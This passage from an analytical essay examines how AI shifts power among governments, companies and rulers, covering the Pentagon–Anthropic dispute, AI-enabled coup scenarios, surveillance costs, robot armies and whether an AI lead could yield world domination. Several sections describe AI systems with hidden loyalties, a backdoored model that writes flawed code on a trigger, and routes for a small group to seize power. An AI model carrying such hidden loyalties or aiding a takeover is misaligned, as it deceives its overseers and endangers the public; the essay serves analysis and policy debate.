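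Relying on more suppliers can make an army's access to its systems less certain. A targeting system may combine Palantir's software, another company's AI model and a third company's servers, and Barrett-Taylor and Ford point out that each part comes with its own contract. If a commander had to satisfy every supplier's rules, there might be no way to know in advance whether the system would be available for a given operation.

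Small countries are the most vulnerable to pressure from technology companies. *Architectures of AI* (Hammond-Errey, 2026) argues that American technology companies have become national security actors that can coerce, influence or reward smaller states deciding whether to use force. For instance, a company could withdraw a service during a conflict or support an adversary. Hammond-Errey writes mainly from Australia, which buys much of its technology from American firms. Her argument fits Ukraine's experience with Starlink well, but it applies less to the United States, where the government can punish the company.

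Not every refusal breaches the state's monopoly on force. Anthropic declined to sell a product for certain purposes, but it did not claim a right to decide who may use violence. The Pentagon could still use another model, or none. Musk's decision over Crimea comes closer to a breach, because Ukraine had decided on an attack and could not carry it out without his consent.

### The case for letting companies refuse

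Supporters of the companies reply that "lawful" is a weak limit when the government interprets the law in secret and technology changes faster than Congress acts. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, welcomed Lin's decision and called the Pentagon's conduct retribution. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the appeals court turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor.

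Dependence on soldiers and officials who might disobey has restrained rulers, and a supplier's refusal is also a restraint of this kind. An AI system that does some of these people's work removes some of them from the decision. The engineers and managers who build the system may then be among the few people left who can refuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor in the case, apparently because they saw similarities to their own position.

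A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that remains true, Anthropic's limits would have done little to restrict the military or protect the public. The limits matter mainly if a later government changes its mind, or calls something lawful that most people would not.

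### If either side abuses its position

Suppose the owner of a satellite network threatens to switch it off during a war unless the government drops an investigation into his business. His own government could prosecute him, seize the network or compel him to supply it, much as Parliament eventually took over the East India Company. Any of these steps might take weeks, and an army can lose a battle within hours. A foreign government that relied on the network could only find another supplier in advance or ask the company's home government for help.

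If a president ordered officials to search Americans' messages for political opponents, and government lawyers approved the order, a company whose terms forbid this could sue or refuse to supply its next model. It could not stop the government from using the model it had already delivered, and if its position were like Anthropic's, it would not know about the search unless someone told it. The government could also turn to a competitor. OpenAI's agreement came within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and other firms had replaced Google on Maven. One company's refusal would therefore mostly delay the government and warn the public. A joint refusal by all the capable suppliers would restrain the government much more.

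A company's power to refuse is thus strongest against small foreign states, including some democracies defending themselves, and weakest against its own powerful government, which supporters of that power most want to restrain. This is a good reason not to rely on companies as the main check on surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it does not justify letting a government ruin a company that refuses. If a supplier states its limits before signing and cannot shut off the product after delivery, the government remains free to buy elsewhere. An army needs protection from suppliers who can shut down its equipment in combat, and it can get much of that protection by writing continuity of service into contracts and keeping a second supplier.

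Limits on what the state may do to its own citizens are better set in law than in supplier contracts, because the state can escape a contract's limits by changing suppliers. Congress has considered a narrower measure to protect companies. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence spending bill in July 2026 included language to stop the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

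### How Washington drew the companies closer

The Pentagon has been most effective when it used ordinary purchasing. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include a clause permitting "any lawful use". A company that wants military business must now accept the clause or risk the same treatment as Anthropic.

The government did not want to lose Anthropic's technology altogether. In April, a few weeks after the blacklisting, White House officials held talks with Amodei about Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. According to news reports Lin cited in her order, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. Michael told CNBC in May that the government was handling the model as a separate national security matter.

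On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press described the accord as a promise by the companies to police themselves. Its terms covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from military work, which suggests that it still thought it needed the president's goodwill.

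On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force with no troops, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Michael. They report to the president and his chief of staff, and have 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. The task force's charter also calls for ways to improve the response to AI incidents under existing legal authority, so the force has gained no new power over companies. But it puts the country's intelligence chief and the official who wrote the case against Anthropic in one office that advises on the whole industry.

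### Where control moved

Within the United States, control has moved towards the national government, though less than its officials suggest. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic as a supplier because it disliked the company's terms, found other suppliers and won in the appeals court. Michael was asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, and said it did not do so for "war activities". Anthropic survived. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but on 19 November it sold shares to the public at 83 dollars each, and they closed that day at 97.17. The government has also become more dependent on the companies it favours, especially Palantir, and may find them harder to discipline if they disagree with it.

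Smaller countries have lost control of their armies' computing to American companies. Some of that control passes to the American government, which can order, pay or threaten those companies. If it gained firm command over the firms that supply its allies' satellite links, cloud storage and targeting software, it could seriously weaken an allied army by withdrawing those services.

None of this control has gone to a global body. All the companies that signed the accord are American, and Trump said on the day of the signing that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. American companies also have much less power over the armies of America's strongest rivals. Russian units suffered when they lost their smuggled Starlink terminals, but Russia kept fighting, and China has its own cloud companies, AI developers and satellites.

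## Whether machines could replace the soldiers and police a ruler needs

A government that controlled every AI supplier in its country would still need soldiers, police and officials to carry out its orders, and could fall if enough of them refused. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could free a ruler from this dependence. They considered both sudden seizures of power by force and elected leaders gradually removing the limits on their own power. Their argument concerns machines that did not exist when they wrote, namely AI systems better than the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and robots that could do everything a soldier does.

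The political scientist Heather Roff made an earlier version of the argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She started from the idea that a ruler stays in power by keeping a "winning coalition" of supporters content, usually by paying them. Autonomous weapons don't need to be paid, she argued, and a ruler who had them could frighten the coalition into supporting him. Roff anticipated the objection that leaders also need large bureaucracies, which weapons cannot replace. Forethought, the research institute where Davidson works, expects AI to do the bureaucracies' work as well.

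Davidson thinks the major change comes when machines replace people completely, because a leader whose soldiers use AI still depends on them. But a reader who replied to Roff pointed out that partial automation could also help a ruler. If riot-control robots needed human operators, there could be fewer operators than there are riot police now, and their superiors could monitor them closely through digital records.

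Suppose, to use invented figures, that a coup needs twenty unit commanders to obey, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all twenty obey is about 12 per cent. If machines reduce the number of commanders needed to two, the chance rises to 81 per cent. Real commanders watch one another before choosing a side, so their decisions are not independent, but a plotter who needs fewer people still has fewer who could refuse.

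### AI that obeys one leader

The simplest way for a head of state to stage a coup is to demand machines that obey him. He may have a respectable reason for the demand, since in many countries he is the lawful commander of the armed forces. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The manufacturer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. Some later obey an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

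A president could also replace government officials with AI systems that carry out his directives after a minimal legal check, including in bodies meant to restrain him, such as electoral commissions. Cheap AI labour would let him enforce existing laws fully against his opponents, which most governments lack the staff to do. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could take over the strikers' jobs.

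In an interview reproduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson said that a robot army loyal to the US president would violate the principles of the constitution. He was unsure it would literally be illegal, because nobody had written laws for such technology.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve the public while secretly favouring one person. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, especially once AI systems did most of the company's research and few employees remained to notice. Those systems would help build later ones, so a hidden loyalty could spread from the company's own computers to products that governments and armies bought. An army could test its machines carefully and still fail to find the loyalty.

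Some evidence suggests that AI systems could, in principle, have hidden loyalties. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model that wrote secure code until a cue indicated that the year had changed, and then wrote code with flaws. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Davidson told the podcast 80,000 Hours that deception of this kind was still crude, and that someone who tried a very large number of inputs would probably detect it. He expects more capable systems to hide their loyalties better. Detection methods should improve too, but nobody knows which will improve faster.

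### Exclusive access to the best systems

A small group could also seize power because its AI is much better than anyone else's. Forethought expects companies to restrict their most dangerous systems for good safety reasons, while their chief executives and a few senior officials insist on full access. Such a group might hack into an army's machines, design weapons and have robots build them in secret, or use better political and legal advice to win elections and then weaken the courts. Amadori and colleagues call a sudden takeover of this kind a "snap coup".

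Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he thought the computers used to develop a very advanced system could afterwards run hundreds of millions of copies of it. A chief executive who secretly diverted 1 per cent of that capacity would have the equivalent of at least a million talented people working out how he could take power.

The plotters might not need to control a whole army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other units did not intervene. However, a million AI planners would be much less useful than a million soldiers, because their plans would still depend on factories, bank accounts and computer networks that belong to other people, some of whom would have good AI systems of their own.

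### Davidson's estimate

Davidson guessed in Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025) that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next thirty years was "10% or something". He thought the risk of a coup would be around 2 per cent if existing political trends continued without AI.

Davidson's estimate of a 10 per cent risk of a coup over thirty years is an informal judgement, not based on a model or a count of similar cases. His reasons were that AI was improving quickly, that the United States had little interest in regulating AI companies, and that Congress and the courts were doing a poor job of restraining the president. Spread evenly, the risk is about 0.35 per cent a year, but Davidson expects most of it to fall in a short period when AI is very powerful and good safeguards are not yet in place. When the interviewer asked about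 the next five years, he gave no figure but said he could not rule out a coup even then, because AI might become good at AI research before it became good at controlling robots.

### Chips, software updates and records

The number of chips a person controls limits how many AI workers he can run. Suppose a president's office and a committee of the legislature have the same model, but the president has a million chips and the committee has a thousand. The president can run a thousand times as many copies, so he can investigate a thousand opponents in the time the committee needs to check one contract. Forethought acknowledges that sharing a model does less good if only a few people control the computing power needed to run it. In the United States, a president would first have to get that computing power from the companies that own most of the data centres.

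Whoever can update or disable a machine may have more power over it than the person holding it. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly five million dollars from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol and drove some of it to Chechnya, where they found that someone had locked it remotely. An army of robots would have the same weakness if its supplier or a ministry could send it new software. Someone with the right access could reprogram ten thousand robots overnight, whereas a general who wants to change the loyalties of ten thousand soldiers has to persuade or replace them.

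Records of movements, messages and payments would help a ruler find opponents before they organised and watch the people who operated his machines. This surveillance would require neither robots nor AI that surpasses human experts. Davidson thinks the AI systems of 2025 were already good enough for a lot of surveillance and online censorship.

### What it would cost to watch a country

A rough calculation shows how cheap automated surveillance might be. Suppose a government uses an AI model to analyze one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million cameras, and each frame is 1,000 tokens, the units in which models process text and images.

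1. The cameras send 10 million frames a second.
2. At 1,000 tokens a frame, the model reads 10 billion tokens a second.
3. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the model reads about 3.15 × 10^17 tokens a year.
4. At $0.10 per million tokens, this costs about $31.5 billion.

The number of cameras is realistic for a large country. In 2019 the research firm IHS Markit forecast that the world would have more than a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021, over half of them in China. But shops and households own many of these, and a government would have to connect them to its network before it could use them.

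This estimate uses a low price and a generous allowance of 1,000 tokens per frame. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that processes images, cost $0.10 per million tokens in 2025. Its successor of March 2026 cost $0.25, which would raise the bill to about $79 billion. However, Google's 2025 models counted a small image as 258 tokens, which would cut the bill to about $8 billion at the 2025 price. Having the model also write a ten-token assessment of each frame, at $0.40 per million tokens, would add only about $1.3 billion. These figures exclude the cameras, network and storage.

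A small model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations for each token it reads. About 200,000 H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed on 8-bit numbers, could therefore handle 10 billion tokens a second. That is roughly a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated China had at the end of 2025. Separate data centres could process separate frames, so limits on large linked clusters would hardly affect this work. Export controls could make such a system more expensive for China but could not prevent it.

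### The comparison with the Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is the usual example of a state that watched its people closely. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 189,000 informants in a population of 16.4 million, or one employee for every 180 people and one informant for every 87.

At the same ratios, the United States would need about 1.9 million employees and 3.9 million informants. At $100,000 each, the employees alone would cost $190 billion a year, about six times the AI bill in the example. A government would also find it easier to trust one computer system than to recruit millions of willing people.

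Electronic surveillance would not do all the work the Stasi did. Informants told the Stasi what people said in kitchens and church halls, where there were no cameras. Stasi officers also recruited, questioned, threatened and arrested people. Phones and messages now reveal much of what informants used to report, but someone still has to make the arrests.

Mistakes would also create a lot of work. The cameras in the example send 864 billion frames a day. If the model wrongly flagged one frame in a million, it would raise 864,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, officers would need 18,000 eight-hour shifts a day to check them. A better model could check the alarms first for only about $4,300 a day, at $5 per million tokens. This would help a lot with random errors, but less with errors that both models make, such as confusing two people who look alike. A ruler willing to arrest innocent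 people could also tolerate many mistakes, though he would waste police time and make new enemies.

The East German government fell even though the Stasi had informants throughout the opposition groups. In October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready, but the authorities did not order them to attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The leaders knew from surveillance who their opponents were, but they still needed enough people willing to use violence against a very large crowd. Cheap AI surveillance would not have solved that problem, though armed robots might have.

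### Armed machines in 2026

Armies already use large numbers of armed machines. Ukraine's government said the country's manufacturers made about 2.2 million drones in 2024. Most were small aircraft steered by a pilot, and many were built to carry a bomb and destroy themselves when they hit their target. Such drones are deadly on a battlefield, but they cannot guard a building for a week, search a house or take a prisoner.

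Ground robots are closer to what a ruler would need, but they are much rarer. *War by Other Means* (Severini 2026) describes a December 2024 attack near the town of Lyptsi, where a Ukrainian brigade captured Russian positions without sending soldiers onto the battlefield. Robots with machine guns advanced while drones attacked from the air, and other machines cleared mines. But soldiers piloted the machines remotely and could have refused. Humanoid robots are rarer still. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, mainly from China and for civilian use.

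Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argued that machines were already replacing soldiers in many battlefield roles, and that this makes it politically easier to go to war. Evidence from Ukraine supports this, but it is weaker evidence about ruling a population, which involves much more than destroying targets.

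Holding a country also takes a much larger force than seizing its capital. Seizing the capital may need only a few battalions, or a few thousand soldiers, and a rich state could probably buy that many armed robots once they worked well. The RAND analyst James Quinlivan concluded in 1995 that forces facing a hostile population have often needed about 20 soldiers and police for every thousand inhabitants. For the United States that would be 6.8 million, more than three times its current number of soldiers and police. One robot might replace several people because it does not sleep, or do less than one person's work if it cannot question a witness. In both cases, a ruler who faced wide resistance would need far more robots than anyone has built, unless fear kept most people at home.

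### People behind the machines

Drones and robots need people to repair, charge, load and transport them. The US Air Force estimated in the early 2010s that it took about 170 people to keep one Predator drone patrol going around the clock. Smaller drones need fewer people each, but their batteries run down in less than an hour and they break often. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, is sceptical of simple predictions about military automation. In *The More Dismal Science* (2024), he points out that gunpowder and aircraft transformed war only after major changes in the systems around them. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) also stresses the institutions that military automation depends on.

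If a ruler's robots need a radio link to human operators, opponents can jam it. Jamming was one of the main reasons Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, by one British estimate. A robot that decides for itself can keep working without the link, but its commander may be unable to stop it or correct a mistake. A dictator would also face the problem described in Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?*, which argues that armies relying on complex AI systems would be harder to govern than well-trained human forces, because the systems behave unpredictably and are open to hacking.

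A robot army would depend on the many people who make its chips, magnets, batteries and spare parts. Few countries could make all of these at home, so most rulers would depend on foreign governments instead of their own soldiers.

These workers have less power to stop a coup than soldiers do, because their refusal takes longer to have an effect. Soldiers who refuse to fire can end a coup in an afternoon. A strike by battery workers might take months to affect a ruler who had stored spare parts, and he could use the time to arrest the strike's leaders. Such a strike would matter more to whether he could stay in power for years. Forethought expects robots eventually to do the factory and repair work too, and cites an estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1 once manufacturers produce them in large numbers. If that happened, the objection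 that machines need people to maintain them would largely disappear. Until then, a ruler who dismissed his soldiers would still need mechanics, programmers and truck drivers.

### Rival forces

Many rulers keep several armed services so that none of them can seize power alone. Saudi Arabia has a national guard separate from its army, and Saddam Hussein had a Republican Guard and then a Special Republican Guard to watch it. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that such rival forces make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating a new force can provoke officers into attempting a coup before that force is ready.

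Human soldiers and police can also fail to act when their leaders want them to. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the head of the KGB, tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The KGB's elite Alpha unit did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Machines could preserve this kind of rivalry if the army, the police and the presidential guard bought robots from different manufacturers, because a plotter would have to control or defeat all three. But the manufacturers might all have used the same company's AI to design the software, and Forethought warns that one flaw or hidden loyalty could then affect most of a country's forces at once. A human army has no comparable weakness, because nobody can change all its soldiers' minds by finding one error. A rival service or a foreign state might also hack the ruler's machines and disable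 them when he needed them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the means of correction fail. For a coup that relies entirely on machines, the explanation would have to cover rival forces, repair crews, foreign suppliers and hackers. Forethought has a plausible answer for each, but most of the answers assume extremely advanced AI and robots. Forethought's argument is therefore much stronger as a warning about a possible future than as an account of what a ruler could do in 2026.

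### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. A robot that rejected an illegal order would replace some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide. But it is difficult to decide whose interpretation of the law the robot should follow. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may both claim that the law supports them. A robot that accepted the president's interpretation would not restrain him, while one that accepted any ruling from a court would let the judges stage a coup. Human soldiers would probably ignore a court that claimed all the powers of government. If robots made such judgements for themselves, generals might not trust them in a war.

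A ruling party can also change the law before it acts, and an AI system that always obeys the law would then help to carry out the party's plans. In Hungary, one of Davidson's examples of democratic decline, Viktor Orbán's party weakened the courts and the independent media largely through laws that its own majority passed.

Audits could look for hidden loyalties, but a proper audit requires access to a model's inner workings, training data and training code, which companies have commercial reasons to refuse. Auditors may also have weaker AI than the company they are checking. If one company were far ahead, only its own systems might be able to check its models, and those systems could share the hidden loyalty.

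A government could give legislators from all the main parties, courts and outside auditors access to the same top AI systems as the president. This would give them equally good advice and a better chance of noticing a plot. But each additional user gives thieves and foreign spies another way into the systems, and the legislators would need enough chips of their own to make much use of the models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

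Forethought suggests that no one person should command enough military machines to stage a coup. Each officer could control only a small group, or orders to a large group could require several officials' approval. It also recommends buying the machines from several suppliers and fitting them with a switch that lets people shut them down remotely. However, an enemy who stole the codes for the switch could disarm the country.

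A leader who wants power will try to remove these limits. Forethought hoped that contracts would be hard to remove, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic weakens that hope, because the government changed suppliers. Dividing command of the machines among several people may last longer, because removing those people would alert others to what the leader was doing. Forethought also argues that many people would seize power only if it were easy, so even imperfect barriers could prevent some attempts.

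In an online discussion, *AI-enabled coups*, one reader suggested that leaders who feared a coup might put their own allies in charge of AI companies and call it a safeguard. Someone replied that very few people can win a contest for power, so nearly everyone would do better to cooperate in preventing one. The first reader agreed but doubted that leaders would see it that way, since both Cold War superpowers had supported dictators whose loyalty was uncertain. Another reader was as worried about hackers as about leaders, because a hacker who impersonated a trusted official could give the same orders.

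### The Trump–Xi statement on military AI

International agreements could also require armies to keep people in command. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on this at their meeting in Shenzhen the day before. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described a narrower promise that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement.

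On the Chinese side, Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi had called for closer communication on the risks of AI and for keeping AI under human control. It did not mention military decisions or an agreement. The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes a commitment, and neither mentions a written text or a way to check compliance. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments reported that Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

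Neither country has been eager to accept formal limits on autonomous weapons. Vision of Humanity reports that 156 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject in November 2025, while the United States, Russia and Israel voted against it and China abstained. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that armies do not necessarily want to remove people from decisions, but each fears that a faster enemy will defeat it if it keeps people involved.

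*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that each country insist that its adversaries keep their weapons under human control, because machines may not show the compassion that people can. It also asks whether military AI systems can leave room for human disobedience. The promise Bessent described would not guarantee that they do. A president who personally ordered an army of robots to attack would satisfy it, because the order would come from a human. The promise also does not cover the police.

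## Whether a lead in AI could become rule over the world

A ruler whose machines did the work of his soldiers and police would still govern only one country. To rule the world, he would have to make every other government obey, including those with nuclear weapons. Writers on AI have suggested that his country might outproduce all the others combined, find a way to disarm them, or lead an alliance so strong that the rest would give in.

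### How a small lead could grow

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asked whether the country that led in AI could, without attacking anyone, gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough for world domination). He called the piece speculative and said he held its conclusions lightly.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every thirty years. They cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers, because children take about twenty years to grow up. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could spend its output on building more of them, which would increase output further, and growth would keep speeding up. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

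A simple equation for this kind of growth is

dY/dt = aY²

Here Y is a country's output, t is time and a is a constant. The growth rate is aY, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. If output starts at Y₀, the solution is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t)

In theory, output becomes infinite at time t = 1/(aY₀). Suppose the leader starts with an output of 2 and its rival with an output of 1.

| Share of the time to the leader's blow-up | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio |
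|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 50 per cent | 4 | 1.33 | 3 to 1 |
| 90 per cent | 20 | 1.82 | 11 to 1 |
| 99 per cent | 200 | 1.98 | 101 to 1 |

If both countries grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 2 to 1 forever.

Most of the lead develops very late. If the leader's growth rate started at 4 per cent a year, the blow-up would come after 25 years. The lead would be only 3 to 1 after twelve and a half years, but 101 to 1 three months before the blow-up, when the leader's output would be doubling about every nine weeks.

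No real economy can become infinite, so the equation must fail at some point. It omits trade, the copying of technology, and intervention by other governments. It also omits physical limits, such as the supply of energy and metals and the time needed to build factories. Davidson thought that the number of factories and machines might eventually double in weeks, but he set aside the question of whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

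### Trade and copying

Countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concluded that a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

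He thought AI might raise the United States' share of world output to about 70 per cent, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so its share can't rise eightfold, and the comparison works only with the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio is now about 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73 per cent of the total. But the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share never rose much above 9 per cent, so its rise is weak evidence that a country already producing a quarter of the world's output could multiply its lead in the same way.

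A country that stopped trading would also lose goods it cannot make, such as ASML's lithography machines. Davidson imagined that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States had been producing more than half the total, it would still produce more than half afterwards, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. He thought that a gradual separation, or a trade deal that let the United States keep pulling ahead, was more plausible.

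Copying troubled Davidson more, because a country behind the frontier can adopt inventions without paying to discover them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He believes OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to build merely by publishing a graph showing that the model improved with more computing time. Physical products are even harder to protect, because a rival can take apart a single robot to learn how it works.

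American companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology themselves, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a great deal by teaching workers in a German factory to make robots, but the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid profitable sales and accept that the country would be poorer in the short run.

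Davidson concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the others from copying it. He could imagine such an effort from a small group that had taken over the country in a coup, or from the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output. He remained unsure whether copying would keep such a bloc below 90 per cent of world output.

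Davidson also considered whether the members of a winning bloc would turn on each other. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to join. He thought a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would have less to fear because its government could stop a faction from breaking away.

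A lead in space might make a temporary advantage permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep its advantage after others matched its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim more than 60 per cent of that energy.

Davidson thought a single company was less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, though he did not rule it out. He imagined a company with a monopoly on the best AI that started with a trillion dollars' worth of machines and factories. If these doubled every month for nine months, they would be worth 512 trillion dollars, more than the 400 trillion he estimated for everyone else's. He initially expected doubling to take about a year and thought the company would probably not succeed, but he later found faster doubling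 more plausible.

Even if Davidson is right about growth, a country could produce most of the world's goods without ruling the world. By Maddison's figures, China produced about a third of world output in 1820 and Britain about a twentieth, yet Britain won the Opium War two decades later. North Korea produces well under a tenth of one per cent of world output and still refuses American demands. A country with an enormous economy could build almost any weapon, but it would have to use those weapons, or threaten to, against governments that would not submit.

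### Disarming a nuclear state

A nuclear state can refuse to submit as long as it has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. To remove that capability, an attacker would have to destroy the weapons on the ground and at sea, prevent anyone from ordering their use, or shoot down the missiles after launch. It would probably need some combination of these.

Submarines are the hardest target. Light and most radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies search mainly by sound. AI could help them pick faint engine noises out of recordings from thousands of sensors, or steer uncrewed vessels that follow a submarine from its port. But the search would have to be nearly perfect, because a single Russian submarine of the newest class carries sixteen missiles, each able to carry several warheads. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of finding each of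 five submarines at sea would have only a 59 per cent chance of finding them all.

A cyber attack might stop leaders from sending nuclear launch orders or launchers from receiving them. Nuclear states have prepared for the loss of their leaders with measures that are hard to hack. British submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership. An attacker could not test its methods against such systems without revealing those methods.

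Specialists disagree about how far technology has already weakened deterrence. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argued that more accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear forces much easier to destroy. They expected computing to improve the search for mobile missiles. Edward Geist of RAND replied in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could also help the side that is hiding, by producing decoys and misleading the other side's sensors. In a 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered AI's effects on finding weapons, disrupting command and defending against missiles, and doubted that it would soon let any state escape retaliation.

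Geist's point is important because an attacker must be confident of stopping almost every warhead, so the other side can deter an attack just by leaving that in doubt. Suppose a first strike destroys 950 of 1,000 warheads and the attacker's defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of the remaining 50. On average five would get through, and the chance that none would is about one in two hundred. Even if the defences had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, a leader who wanted to rule the world would have to accept about a 40 per cent chance of losing at least one city.

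### Interceptors in orbit

Missile defence has attracted new interest because launching satellites has become much cheaper. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome. Its most disputed part would be interceptors in orbit that ram a missile while its engines are still burning. At that stage the missile is one large, bright object. A few minutes later it may release several warheads and dozens of cheap decoys, which are hard to tell apart using defences on the ground. The US Space Force has awarded contracts for prototypes and hopes to demonstrate interceptors in 2028.

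In 2026 Forethought's *ForeWord*, the institute's newsletter, published estimates of what such weapons could do at different scales.

| Purpose | Interceptors | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attack satellites over hours or days | About 24 in medium orbit | $4–5 billion |
| Stop other countries' launches into space | Another 310–880 in low orbit | $7–14 billion in total |
| Stop the missiles of a small nuclear state | 3,100–8,800 | $35–93 billion |
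| Stop the missiles of a near-equal nuclear power | 74,000–458,000 | $0.7–4.6 trillion |

Interceptors in orbit keep moving, and one that is over Siberia now will soon be over the Pacific, so the defender needs hundreds in orbit for each one within reach of a launch site. A design by the Congressional Budget Office uses about 7,800 interceptors to deal with ten missiles launched almost together, or 780 for each missile. At the same ratio, 300 missiles would require 234,000 interceptors, which falls within Forethought's range. Forethought's figures imply a price of about $10 million per interceptor. If the ratio held, the defender would have to spend nearly $8 billion for every missile its rival added in the same area, far more than the missile would cost.

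Experts disagree about Golden Dome's prospects. *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, judges that cheaper launches have made defence from space more feasible than ever, and warns that China has invested in anti-satellite weapons and in a system that could bombard targets from orbit. According to an article in War on the Rocks, working interceptors could stop a large part of a missile attack and upset the nuclear balance. But Samson and West (2026), in *Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble*, reply that the idea failed under President Reagan and will fail again.

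Costs are also uncertain. *Missing the Mark* (2026), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion over twenty years for an ambitious version of the whole programme. It also cites an analysis that puts a robust set of orbital interceptors alone at more than $6 trillion, above Forethought's upper figure. A workshop summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2025), at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, says that Golden Dome cannot protect the whole country and that there is no political basis for trying to cancel out Russia's and China's deterrents.

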